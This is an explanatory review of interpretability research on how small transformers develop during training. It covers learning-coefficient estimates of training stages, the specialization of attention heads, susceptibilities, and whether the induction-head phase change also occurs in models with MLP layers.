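In LM4, two second-layer heads (7 and 8) become induction heads, according to their prefix-matching scores, and the ICL score drops. The model gets better at predicting the later tokens of "D/urs/ley" when the name has appeared earlier in the text. At 102,400 tokens per step, LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues had placed the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion, so token counts are not a reliable way to locate it in a differently trained model.

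The induction circuit takes shape over three stages, LM2 to LM4, beginning before its heads become visible. The composition score between the future induction heads and first-layer heads starts rising near the beginning of LM2, thousands of steps before the attention patterns change. In LM3 and LM4, the induction heads keep composing with the two previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fall.

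**LM5**, the last stage, covers two thirds of training, and the loss falls by almost as much as in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues identified no particular development in it. They expect the LLC of the whole model to reflect only large changes, so a long stage may contain many small ones.

### How much of the LLC curve repeats the loss curve

The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from the average loss at the sampled weights, so the estimate rises if the checkpoint improves while the loss at the sampled weights stays the same. Dividing each change in the LLC by 21.7 converts it back to nats, and comparing the result with the change in checkpoint loss shows how much this effect contributes. The comparison is approximate because the losses in the table are from a test set, while the estimator uses sampling batches.

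In LM4, the LLC rose by 8.62, which corresponds to 0.40 nats and equals the fall in the checkpoint's loss. The average loss of the weights sampled around the checkpoint did not change. This agrees with the usual reading of a higher LLC, because an induction circuit that stops working when its weights move slightly requires those weights to be specified precisely. But it also means the rise in the LLC and the drop in loss are largely the same observation.

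The LLC curve contains information that the loss curve does not. In LM5 the loss fell by 0.34 nats while the LLC rose by only 1.77, equivalent to 0.08 nats, so most of the improvement remained when the weights were perturbed. In LM3 the loss fell by about 0.25 nats at the perturbed weights sampled for the estimate but by only 0.18 at the checkpoint itself, so the LLC estimate fell. The loss fell in every stage, and Hoogland and colleagues note that the stage boundaries are harder to see in the language model's loss than in the regression model's.

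### The one-layer model and other random seeds

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer attention-only model, which cannot form an induction circuit in the usual way. Its early training closely resembles that of the two-layer model. At step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model, its bigram score reaches a minimum, the positional embedding starts to matter, and the n-gram scores begin to rise.

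This step is the first boundary on the LLC curve in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer model's estimated LLC peaks around step 400 and then falls until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause of this fall. Because of the extra boundary, "stage 2" is a different development in each model, and stages can only be matched by using the separate measures, not by counting boundaries. The same problem arises when comparing models with and without MLP layers.

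The fall in the LLC is also relevant to LM3. In both models, the LLC drops shortly before a noticeable bump in the loss. The one-layer model has no second layer for an induction head, so a falling LLC alone doesn't show that an induction circuit is forming.

Hoogland and colleagues trained the two-layer model from five seeds, varying the initial weights and the order of the data, to see whether the stages depend on chance. LM1 to LM4 appear in all five runs. LM5 splits into further stages in three of them, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers draw no conclusion from the split. The repetition across seeds makes it unlikely that the small dip in LM3 is just noise. The comparison consists of loss and LLC curves, so it supports the division into stages more directly than it supports the account of what forms in each.

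### Does a plateau mark the end of a stage?

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. This can make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier single-weight example with loss u², suppose the checkpoint is at u = 1 instead of at the minimum. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the samples center on u = 0.70, where the loss is much lower than at the checkpoint, and the estimate is about −11, although a true LLC can never be negative. Raising γ to 10,000 brings the estimate to about −0.2, but the estimate would then hardly depend on the shape of the loss.

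Estimates can be negative. This happened in the autoencoder study by Chen and colleagues, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), when some chains dropped to a better solution during sampling. A smaller step size helped but required more steps. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) studies the same weakness using toy losses such as u² and u²v², for which the correct estimate is known, and adds a hidden constant to the loss so that its lowest value is unknown. Its second set of experiments follows networks during training, away from equilibrium.

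Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training once the localization is strong enough. They find it surprising that the method works far from any minimum, and suggest that it may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights. Nobody has identified such a function, and until someone does, the case for the plateaus depends on whether they coincide with changes in other measures.

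The alignment is good at step 900, where three separate measures turn at once, and fairly good at 8,500 steps, where the prefix-matching scores begin to rise. It is looser at 6,500 steps. Composition within the circuit starts long before then, the previous-token scores keep rising well past the next boundary, and the fall in the LLC is unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may involve interactions between heads and recommend investigating the mechanism. A simpler possibility worth checking is that the weights grow during the stage. The sampler moves weights by a fixed absolute amount, so the same disturbance would become relatively smaller and could do less damage. Anyone repeating the measurement should record the size of the weights alongside the LLC, as Hoogland and colleagues did.

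Another concern is the small vocabulary, which the researchers themselves think may make the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent. With 5,000 tokens, individual bigrams are frequent, so the model can learn most of them quickly and then plateau before learning anything else. A larger vocabulary spreads the same text over many more distinct bigrams, making each one rarer. The model would still be learning rare bigrams while it learned longer patterns, and the plateau might become less distinct or disappear. If a test with MLP layers also switched to a standard vocabulary and the first boundary vanished, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

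Even a perfect alignment would only be a correlation, because none of these measurements involves changing degeneracy to see whether the stages change. Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of a causal connection to future work. The paper's titles reflect similar caution. In an earlier title, degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, while the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 joins the two only with "and". The researchers present their two models only as case studies, since other data, architectures, training algorithms or settings may produce different developments.

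## Measuring how attention heads specialize in the same model

The LLC curve used to define stages LM1 to LM5 covers all 3.4 million weights at once, so it can't show which parts of the model change in a given stage. Wang and colleagues therefore used the refined LLC to compute a separate curve for each of the 16 attention heads in the same trained model. Researchers can refine the LLC by weights, data, or both.

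### The LLC of a single head

Each head has four matrices (query, key, value and output) of 256 × 32 weights each, or about 33,000 weights in total. The weight-refined LLC holds every other weight at its checkpoint value and treats the loss as a function of the head's weights alone. The definition through shrinking volumes still applies, and so does the estimator, except that SGLD updates only the head's weights.

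The data-refined LLC replaces the training data with other data, such as computer code, in both the sampling steps and the average loss. Wang and colleagues interpret a head's weight-refined LLC as a measure of the information the head holds about all patterns in the training data. On this view, if the data is also changed, the LLC measures how much of that information concerns the chosen data.

Changing the data makes it even less likely that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss, because small changes to the weights of a model trained on general text could probably lower its loss on code.

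The LLC values for separate heads do not add up to the value for the whole model, as two of the small losses from the first section show. For (u + v)², the full LLC is 1/2. Fixing v at zero leaves u², and fixing u at zero leaves v², so each weight alone also has an LLC of 1/2, and the two sum to 1. For u²v² at the point where both weights are zero, fixing either weight makes the loss zero everywhere, so each weight alone has an LLC of 0, although the full LLC is 1/2. A head with a low value may therefore still share a complex structure with another head.

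Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps for each estimate, with a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30 and a localization strength of γ = 200. Localization this strong can change even the order of the estimates, which Wang and colleagues trust more than the absolute values. With their settings, the estimate is 0.38 for the loss 10u² and 0.23 for u² + v². The true values are 1/2 and 1, so the order is reversed. In the same way, a head whose weights strongly affect the loss could get a higher estimate than a more complex head whose weights affect it less.

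### Sorting the 16 heads by what they do

To find out whether the curves mean anything, Wang and colleagues needed a description of each head that did not depend on the LLC. They obtained it by ablation, which means disabling a part of the model and measuring the damage:

1. Replace the head's output with its average over the dataset. In a subset of 100,000 training samples, find the 1,000 token positions where this raises the loss most.
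2. At each position, record which earlier token the head attends to most.
3. Compare the position with four patterns in a fixed order and assign the first that fits. The order is induction, bracket matching, skip n-gram (a phrase with a gap, such as "prevent … from") and ordinary n-gram.
4. Classify the head by the pattern that explains the most positions, and check the result by hand.

They had already identified the previous-token and induction heads, which both show up in induction patterns but attend to different tokens. The bracket-matching category also includes quotation marks, pairs such as "neither … nor", and questions that open with "Why" and close with a question mark.

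Their numbering starts at zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. The previous-token heads described earlier as heads 2 and 5 are 0:1 and 0:4, and the two induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7.

| Head | Type | Predictions that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Multigram | n-grams, especially prepositional phrases |
| 0:1 | Previous-token | Induction patterns, especially proper nouns |
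| 0:2 | Multigram | n-grams, tokens after parentheses |
| 0:3 | Multigram | n-grams |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | Induction patterns, especially dates and multiple spaces |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Several n-grams; role unclear |
| 0:6 | Multigram | n-grams, tokens after quotations |
| 0:7 | Multigram (brackets) | Nested brackets, starts of sentences |
| 1:0 | Multigram | Numbers, prices, "years ago" |
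| 1:1 | Multigram | Proper nouns, the end of "more … than" |
| 1:2 | Multigram | Dates, starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | Multigram (brackets) | "neither … nor", questions, abbreviations |
| 1:4 | Multigram | News phrases, "prevent … from" |
| 1:5 | Multigram (brackets) | Brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6 | Induction | Repeated sequences, especially in code |
| 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences |

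Wang and colleagues classed 11 of the 16 heads as multigram heads, a category made up of the heads left over after they had identified the other types. The evidence for individual labels varies. In their automatic procedure, bracket matching explained 98 percent of the positions for head 1:5, but only 43 percent for 1:3 and 23 percent for 0:7. They still labeled 1:3 and 0:7 as bracket heads because no other pattern explained more positions and manual inspection supported the label. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token, and the researchers do not fully understand what it contributes.

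### Do heads of one type develop alike?

Wang and colleagues then grouped the heads by their LLC curves alone. They joined each head's curve on ordinary text to its curve on code and applied four clustering algorithms to each layer. In the second layer, every algorithm separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, and one pair was the two bracket heads.

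The first layer's heads cluster less neatly. With two clusters, multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head gets its own cluster, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0's unusual history may explain this. At step 8,500 it spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text, and it came to resemble the other multigram heads only later.

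The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, since the usual quality scores don't work well with eight curves per layer. There are only 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight, so a correct split in one layer of one model would be modest evidence. Results from other training runs, described below, strengthen it.

The height of the curves also seems to reflect how much each head has memorized. In the second layer, the heads with the highest LLC at the end of training had memorized the most distinct multigrams, while the induction and bracket-matching heads had lower values. This fits interpreting the LLC as description length, because the induction rule "find the last occurrence and copy what followed" is much shorter than a list of phrases.

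Alternatively, the estimate may partly measure how much the model relies on a head. Wang and colleagues also ablated the heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text. Ranking the heads by the damage this caused gave a very similar order to ranking them by refined LLC. Complex heads may simply be important ones, but strong localization would also make the two rankings similar.

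### An induction head that favors code

Induction patterns are frequent in code, where variable names and syntax often repeat, while many memorized English phrases are rare there. Wang and colleagues therefore expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on ordinary text, and multigram heads that store phrases uncommon in code to have a lower one. The estimates matched both predictions.

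Wang and colleagues also found a difference between heads 1:6 and 1:7 that they had not predicted. At the end of training, the two heads have nearly the same LLC on ordinary training text, but 1:6 has a clearly higher LLC on code. To check this, the researchers looked at the predictions that worsened most when they ablated each head. Those for 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters. They describe the head as partly specialized to code, which seems fair for a comparison that rests on selected examples.

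The two heads also form at different times. On code, the LLC of 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before that of 1:6. The ICL score gives an independent test, because ablating one induction head leaves only the other to produce in-context learning. The score falls around the time of 1:6's LLC peak when 1:7 is ablated, and around 1:7's earlier peak when 1:6 is ablated. The LLC of both heads' combined weights peaks when the unablated model's ICL score finishes falling. The apparent single transition in the whole model's score is therefore at least two transitions, one for each head.

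Changing the data for the whole model instead of a single head reveals much less. Wang and colleagues tried collections of stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and foreign languages, as well as code, and the LLC curves were mostly shifted copies of the original, except for code. For some of the other datasets, the fall in the LLC that marks LM3 came slightly earlier, between about steps 5,500 and 8,000. The researchers suspect that their higher value of nβ caused this, so anyone comparing stage boundaries between models should keep the sampler settings the same.

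### The multigram circuit

A single head can predict a skip-trigram, but longer multigrams may require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues looked for such combinations from LM3 onward, because that is roughly when the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model. They call what they found the multigram circuit and support it with several kinds of evidence.

They began with a data-refined LLC that uses a trained one-layer model as its source of data. They replaced the ordinary loss with the KL divergence between the two-layer model's predictions and those of the one-layer model. The resulting LLC should reflect the information a head holds about patterns simple enough for a one-layer model to predict.

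Early in training, the one-layer version of the LLC closely follows the LLC on ordinary text. The two begin to diverge around LM3, when the one-layer version starts to fall for the first-layer multigram heads but is still rising for the second-layer heads. By the end of training, the first-layer multigram heads show some of the largest relative decreases. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also show large decreases, but they had clearly shifted from simple phrases to other work. Ablations indicated that the first-layer multigram heads had not made this shift, so their decrease needed another explanation.

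Comparing ablations at step 8,500 with those at the end of training suggests that second-layer heads took over simple phrases, while some first-layer heads began to support them. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to predict pieces of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and by the end it supported bracket matching. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". Head 1:0 later took over that phrase, and 0:0 then predicted "ago" only as a word ending, as in "Santiago". Head 1:1 similarly took over predicting "than" in "more … than" from 0:7.

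The best causal evidence comes from path patching, a method for isolating the effect of one part of the model on another. Wang and colleagues made up sentences with parentheses and studied head 1:5, the main bracket-matching head:

1. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the model again with nothing ablated, but replaced the output of 1:5 with the saved one.

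The first-layer heads can then affect the prediction only through their influence on 1:5, since everything else in the second run is normal. At the end of training, the intervention raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. The effect on nested brackets appeared around when the researchers expected the first-layer heads to change roles.

The difference makes sense, because handling nested brackets requires more than finding an opening bracket. In "(a (b) c", one bracket has been closed and one is still open, while in "a (b) c" none is open. A head that only searches for an opening bracket finds one in both texts, so it cannot by itself distinguish brackets that have been closed from those still open.

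Composition scores show the same pattern across more heads. K-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2 and then rise together in LM4. Over the same period, composition between multigram heads and induction heads starts to decline.

The evidence for a bracket-matching circuit is therefore fairly good, and Wang and colleagues believe they are the first to find a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence that the other multigram heads cooperate in the same way is weaker, because it depends on composition scores and a handful of phrases that changed heads. The path patching covered only head 1:5 and artificial sentences.

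### Checks against other measures

The LLC takes a lot of tuning, and simpler measures might have shown the same thing. Wang and colleagues compared it with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, describes curvature at a single point. SGLD uses only first derivatives but at many nearby points, so the two methods are unlikely to have the same errors.

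For the whole model, the Hessian trace shows the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not between LM2 and LM3. After LM4 it keeps rising, while the LLC nearly levels off. For single heads, the trace partly separates the head types, although head 1:6 looks much like a multigram head. On code, the results were too noisy to interpret. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, a related measure, gave a similar but noisier curve. The rank of the Hessian is more closely linked to theory, since half the rank is a lower bound for the LLC, but the estimates depended too much on arbitrary settings.

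In their overview, the researchers say that the LLC consistently does better than these alternatives. Their detailed results are more mixed, and they call some of the comparisons inconclusive.

Ablation identifies the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7 from how their importance changes over training, and it takes less computation than estimating the LLC. It also shows more clearly that 0:0 was unusual for much of training. The refined LLC is better at distinguishing 1:6 and showing that 0:0 ends up as a multigram head. Someone with limited compute could reasonably start with ablations and estimate refined LLCs only for the heads that remain unclear.

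### The same heads in other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times with different random seeds. They found these heads:

| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction | Remaining heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 11 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | 13 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | 13 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 11 |

The remaining heads all appear to be multigram heads. The same types therefore recur across runs, but their positions and numbers vary. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly sorted the heads of the other runs correctly, with some errors in the first layer, such as failing to distinguish the current-token head in run 3. Runs 2 and 3 have only one induction head each, so they cannot use separate heads for induction in code and in other text, as the original model does.

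The stages are less stable than the head types. Some of these runs have no LM3, defined as a period in which the whole model's LLC falls, whereas Hoogland and colleagues saw LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs. The studies used different sampler settings and the fall is small, so the disagreement may come from the estimates rather than the models. The disagreement still weakens the case for treating LM3 as a reliable stage.

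The refined LLCs suggest that the fall in the whole-model LLC comes from the multigram heads. In all four runs, the LLCs of these heads begin to fall after LM2, even where the whole-model LLC does not. If the heads are losing simple phrases at that point, the whole-model LLC may dip whenever their decrease outweighs the growth elsewhere. This remains a guess, because the LLCs of single heads don't sum to the whole-model LLC.

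### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues used the same four trained models to study how each head responds to particular kinds of text. Perturbing one component raises the loss by some amount on average. Their measure, the susceptibility, is the rate at which that average rise changes as the data shift slightly toward something else, such as code or a single token in its context. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the model or resampling for every change in the data.

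For one head and one token, the estimate is

χ = −mean(φ · d) + mean(φ) · mean(d)

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss for one sample of the head's weights, and d is the loss on the chosen token minus the average loss over all tokens. Suppose two samples give φ = 0.1 and 0.3, with d = 1.0 and 1.4. The mean of the products is 0.26 and the product of the means is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so χ = 0.24 − 0.26 = −0.02. The result is negative because the perturbation that raises the overall loss more also raises this token's loss more relative to the average.

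Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as the head expressing the token, which roughly means helping to predict it, and a positive susceptibility as the head suppressing it. They found no clear relation between susceptibilities and the heads' direct effects on the logits, so a head that "suppresses" a token doesn't necessarily lower its logit.

They estimated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each dataset and arranged the results in a table with one column per head. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer separately to find the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation.

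The first component accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. All heads contribute to it about equally. It separates word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from spaces and word beginnings, and Baker and colleagues connect it with learning where words begin and end.

The estimator may produce part of this shared pattern. In practice, the last average in the formula comes from samples in which all the model's weights vary, not only the head's, so it is the same for all 16 heads. A token whose loss rises unusually fast when the whole model is perturbed will get a higher susceptibility for every head, whatever that head does.

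The paper's main result is the second component, which separates the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from the rest. In the data, it separates repeated sequences from word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them. The same division of heads appeared in all four training runs, although the positions of the heads differed between runs. The analysis did not require knowing in advance which heads belonged to the circuit or that a circuit existed.

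In the second layer, this component accounts for only 0.39 percent of the variance. It is small but not random, since repeated draws of tokens gave nearly the same result. The third component accounts for even less. It is related to closing brackets and includes the three bracket-matching heads, along with others.

Susceptibilities also contain information that ablation misses. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after they set the head's output to zero, and found a negligible correlation. This result alone could also mean that the susceptibilities are mostly noise, so the recovery of the induction circuit is the more important check.

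### A map of the tokens during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* uses susceptibilities to visualize how the model develops. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it can be treated as a point in 16-dimensional space. The researchers plotted 260,000 of these points with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbors together when it maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions. They repeated this at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

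The points form a long, thin body, because one component accounts for most of the variance. At step 900, different kinds of tokens are mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, roughly LM4, the body thickens and repeated sequences collect along one side. Measured without UMAP, the second component's share of the variance among the repeated sequences grows from 2.3 to 6.4 percent, which confirms the change. This timing agrees with the earlier dating of the induction circuit by prefix-matching and ICL scores.

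The new finding is a cluster of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and newlines) that follow other spacing tokens, which the researchers call the spacing fin. Tokens with more spaces before them tend to lie farther out, so the model seems to distinguish short runs of spaces from long ones, and perhaps to count the spaces. Many heads may be involved, and nobody has yet worked out the mechanism. UMAP can create false clusters, so the researchers varied its settings widely and discarded any feature that didn't appear every time.

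All four runs produced a spacing fin and a similar arrangement of token types. Only in runs 1 and 2 did a group of spacing tokens first separate from the main body. The researchers call the overall agreement universal, although the four runs share one design and one kind of data. They acknowledge that the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent, since many texts contain spaces as separate tokens. They name the small attention-only model as their main limitation.

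### Findings most likely to change with MLP layers

In this model, the embedding and unembedding matrices can store bigrams, but the heads have to store any longer phrase. In a model with MLP layers that could store those phrases instead, the multigram heads would be the most likely to become fewer or change their role. This is a prediction, since all the measurements above come from models without MLP layers.

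If it is right, the LLCs of these heads should fall relative to those of the induction heads, and the link between a head's LLC and the number of phrases it has memorized should weaken. The ablation labels might not change, because disabling a head that brings "prevent" to an MLP layer would damage the prediction of "from" just as much as disabling a head that stores the phrase itself. A model with MLP layers could therefore appear to have as many multigram heads as an attention-only model, even if those heads memorize nothing.

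The small vocabulary also gives these heads more split words to handle, since the tokenizer splits even "than" into "th" and "an". With a larger vocabulary, fewer heads could therefore belong to this class, whether or not the model has MLP layers.

The multigram circuit is the next most likely to change when MLP layers are added. A first-layer MLP could combine several tokens into one feature for the second layer to use, which would reduce the role of pairs of heads. Matching nested brackets should change less, because it still requires attention to connect tokens at different positions.

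The contrast that Baker and colleagues found between the induction circuit and the other heads could also change. Most of the other heads are multigram heads, which may appear to suppress repeated sequences because they predict a memorized phrase instead. If the phrases were stored elsewhere, the induction heads might still stand out, but the other heads would do different work.

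## Does the induction phase change occur in transformers with MLP layers?

The induction phase change also occurs in language models with MLP layers, provided they have at least two layers. Induction heads form early in training, and in-context learning improves in the same short period. Researchers have established this with attention scores, losses and ablations, none of which depends on the LLC. It is less clear how much of these models' in-context learning the heads account for, and whether the models always learn bigrams, n-grams and induction in that order.

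### The same small models with and without MLP layers

The cleanest comparison is still the original one by Olsson and colleagues, who trained small transformers of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, on the same text in the same order. Every model had a width of 768, 12 heads per layer, a context of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of about 65,000. They trained each model once, on about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint roughly every 50 million tokens. They then repeated both series on a dataset of only internet books.

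The phase change appeared in both versions and on both datasets, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models did not show it, even with an MLP layer. Olsson and colleagues describe the results with MLP layers as essentially the same as those without. (The 1 to 3 billion range comes from their training details for the small models, while the 2.5 to 5 billion range given earlier comes from their general account of the phase change.)

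The learning rate was still warming up during the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the warm-up ended in the middle of the phase change. This can't explain why induction heads form, but it may have made the timing look more similar in the two versions. If neither version could go through the phase change until the learning rate was high enough, the warm-up could have hidden a modest delay or speedup from the MLP layers.

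Olsson and colleagues also examined larger models with MLP layers, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. These show the same pattern in much less detail, since each has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly spaced by doubling the number of steps. The checkpoints around the phase change are at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens and then, for most of the models, at 4.3 billion. They show that in-context learning improved early, but they are too far apart to show how abruptly.

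### Why the causal evidence is weaker with MLP layers

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it.

| Evidence | Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some, most | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Some, most | Medium | Medium | Weak |
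| Ablation | Some | Strong | Strong | – |
| Ablation | Most | Strong | Medium | – |
| Mechanism | Some | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Mechanism | Most | Weak | – | – |

The grades for timing are the same in every column, so the evidence for a phase change is about as good in models with MLP layers as in models without them, but the two kinds of model differ in what one can conclude about its cause.

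In a small attention-only model, in-context learning has to come from the attention heads, and their contributions essentially add up. Ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. With MLP layers, some of it can come from interactions between heads and neurons, which makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron improves late predictions by 0.2 nats, but only when two heads have both written to the residual stream. Removing either head loses the full 0.2 nats, so adding up the two ablations would attribute 0.4 nats to the heads, twice the real effect, and none to the neuron.

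The ablation results are also less clear in models with MLP layers. In the four-layer model, the effects are much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changes the ICL score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained.

The "strong" grade for mechanism in small models with MLP layers depends on a simple argument, that an induction head must help whenever text repeats. It doesn't depend on reverse engineering the induction heads in such models, which the researchers say elsewhere they could not do. The argument applies with or without MLP layers, but it doesn't estimate how much the head helps.

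### The circuit in Pythia

More recent work provides some of the missing mechanistic evidence. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examines 22 training checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a public family of language models with MLP layers and 154 released checkpoints per model. Li identified the strongest previous-token head at the end of training and traced it backward through the checkpoints.

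The head shows no previous-token behavior until about 0.5 billion tokens. In both models, its score rises from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so this rise occurs between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. Prefix matching, composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads, and a measure of in-context learning all follow within a window of 1 to 4 billion tokens. This last measure is the difference in loss between the second and first copies of a repeated random sequence, so it tests copying more directly than the ICL score does, but does not capture how much the model gains from context in ordinary text.

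Li also tested whether the two kinds of head are connected. In the 410-million-parameter model, one early-layer head has a higher K-composition score with each of the three induction heads examined than any other earlier head does. Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which lets a head's attention depend on the distance between tokens. Li removed the part of this mechanism that distinguishes a token one place back from a token one place ahead. Removing it from the early head raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24, the largest effect among the model's 384 heads. In Pythia-1.4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, the same intervention had its largest effect when applied to one of the top two previous-token heads.

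This is good evidence that a previous-token head feeds induction in models with MLP layers, as one does in the two-layer model. It doesn't show that the information always travels directly between the heads, because Li changed one head at a time and did not use path patching. An MLP layer between them could carry part of the information. The result also comes from a single-author preprint.

In the two-layer attention-only model, composition between the heads began to rise near the start of stage LM2, at about 0.1 billion tokens. This early rise did not recur in Pythia, where composition was still at its baseline at 0.5 billion tokens and rose only with the rest of the circuit. The two studies used different models and compared different sets of heads, so the difference may be unrelated to MLP layers. Still, early composition seems the least certain part of the induction account to transfer.

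### Induction heads in 3-billion-parameter models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on three models with MLP layers, all based on a 36-layer design with 3 billion parameters. One is an ordinary transformer, another reuses a block of layers within each forward pass, and the third starts with four layers and grows to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers.

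The growing model gives the best indication of when induction heads formed. Kapl and colleagues selected the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end of training and traced their ancestry through the duplications. Ten descend from two heads that already scored highly before the first duplication. By the published schedule, that duplication came at about 6.5 billion tokens. The other two descend from heads that developed induction behavior later. Most checkpoints are about 4.7 billion tokens apart, so a phase change like Pythia's could begin and end before the first one.

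Kapl and colleagues ablated selected induction heads and function-vector heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Function-vector heads carry information about a task from worked examples in the prompt to the point where the model has to answer. In all three models, removing induction heads reduced the gain between roughly the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples.

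The losses at individual positions complicate this result. In the ordinary transformer, removing 9 percent of heads raised the loss on later tokens more when those were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads. This is compatible with the smaller effect on the ICL score, because the score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. An ablation that adds 0.5 nats at both positions leaves the score unchanged, while one that adds 0.1 nats at the 50th and 0.3 at the 500th makes it worse by 0.2.

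Induction heads therefore contribute causally to in-context learning even in a fairly large model with MLP layers. Whether they account for most of it depends heavily on what one means by in-context learning, and for few-shot tasks this looks doubtful. Kapl and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which many function-vector heads start out behaving like induction heads, which makes the two types harder to distinguish.

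### Comparing the timing in tokens

The two-layer model's induction heads form during stage LM4, which lasts from 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens. This overlaps with the windows for Olsson and colleagues' small models and for Pythia, but the overlap is weaker evidence of replication than it seems because token counts depend strongly on the training setup.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured this dependence in models with MLP layers. Their smallest design has two layers with eight heads each, like the model of Hoogland and colleagues, although it is much wider. They trained it with many combinations of batch size and context length, added larger models with 12 and 24 layers, and included six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they located the point where the prefix-matching score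 starts to climb. A simple formula fits these points well:

N ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context length. Doubling the batch size raises N by about 55 percent and lowers the number of steps by about 23 percent. Model size made no detectable difference. Repeating six of the configurations with three random seeds gave similar onsets.

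The formula can be applied to the other models for comparison:

| Model | MLP layers | Tokens per step | Observed timing (billion tokens) | Onset from formula (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, two layers | No | 0.1 million | 0.87–1.74 | 0.15 |
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | With and without | About 1 million | 1–3 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-160m and 410m | Yes | 2.1 million | 1–4 | 0.82 |
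| Kapl and colleagues, growing model | Yes | 2.4 million | Before 6.5 | 0.74 |

Pythia matches the formula well, as expected, since Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models to fit it. The formula puts the onset for the two-layer attention-only model near step 1,400, but the prefix-matching scores began to rise around step 8,500, later by a factor of about six.

The results of Olsson and colleagues suggest that leaving out MLP layers does not delay induction heads. Their small models also formed induction heads late, taking nearly three times as long as the formula predicts, both with and without MLP layers. The formula may work less well for their context of 8,192 tokens, which is longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues used. Still, something other than the absence of MLP layers must be able to produce a large gap between the predicted and observed timing.

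There are several possible explanations. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all the models they trained themselves, so their formula can't predict the effect of a different rate. Hoogland and colleagues used twice that rate, which would more likely speed up learning than slow it down. The long warm-up could explain part of the delay in Olsson and colleagues' models. Vocabulary size may also matter, as Aoyama and colleagues expect. The two-layer model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of the size they used for natural text.

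The position embedding can also change when induction forms. Li trained two-layer attention-only models on an artificial copying task and varied only how they encoded position. Induction formed after 600 steps on average with learned position vectors, and after 940 with the rotary embeddings that Pythia uses. Hoogland and colleagues' model uses neither scheme.

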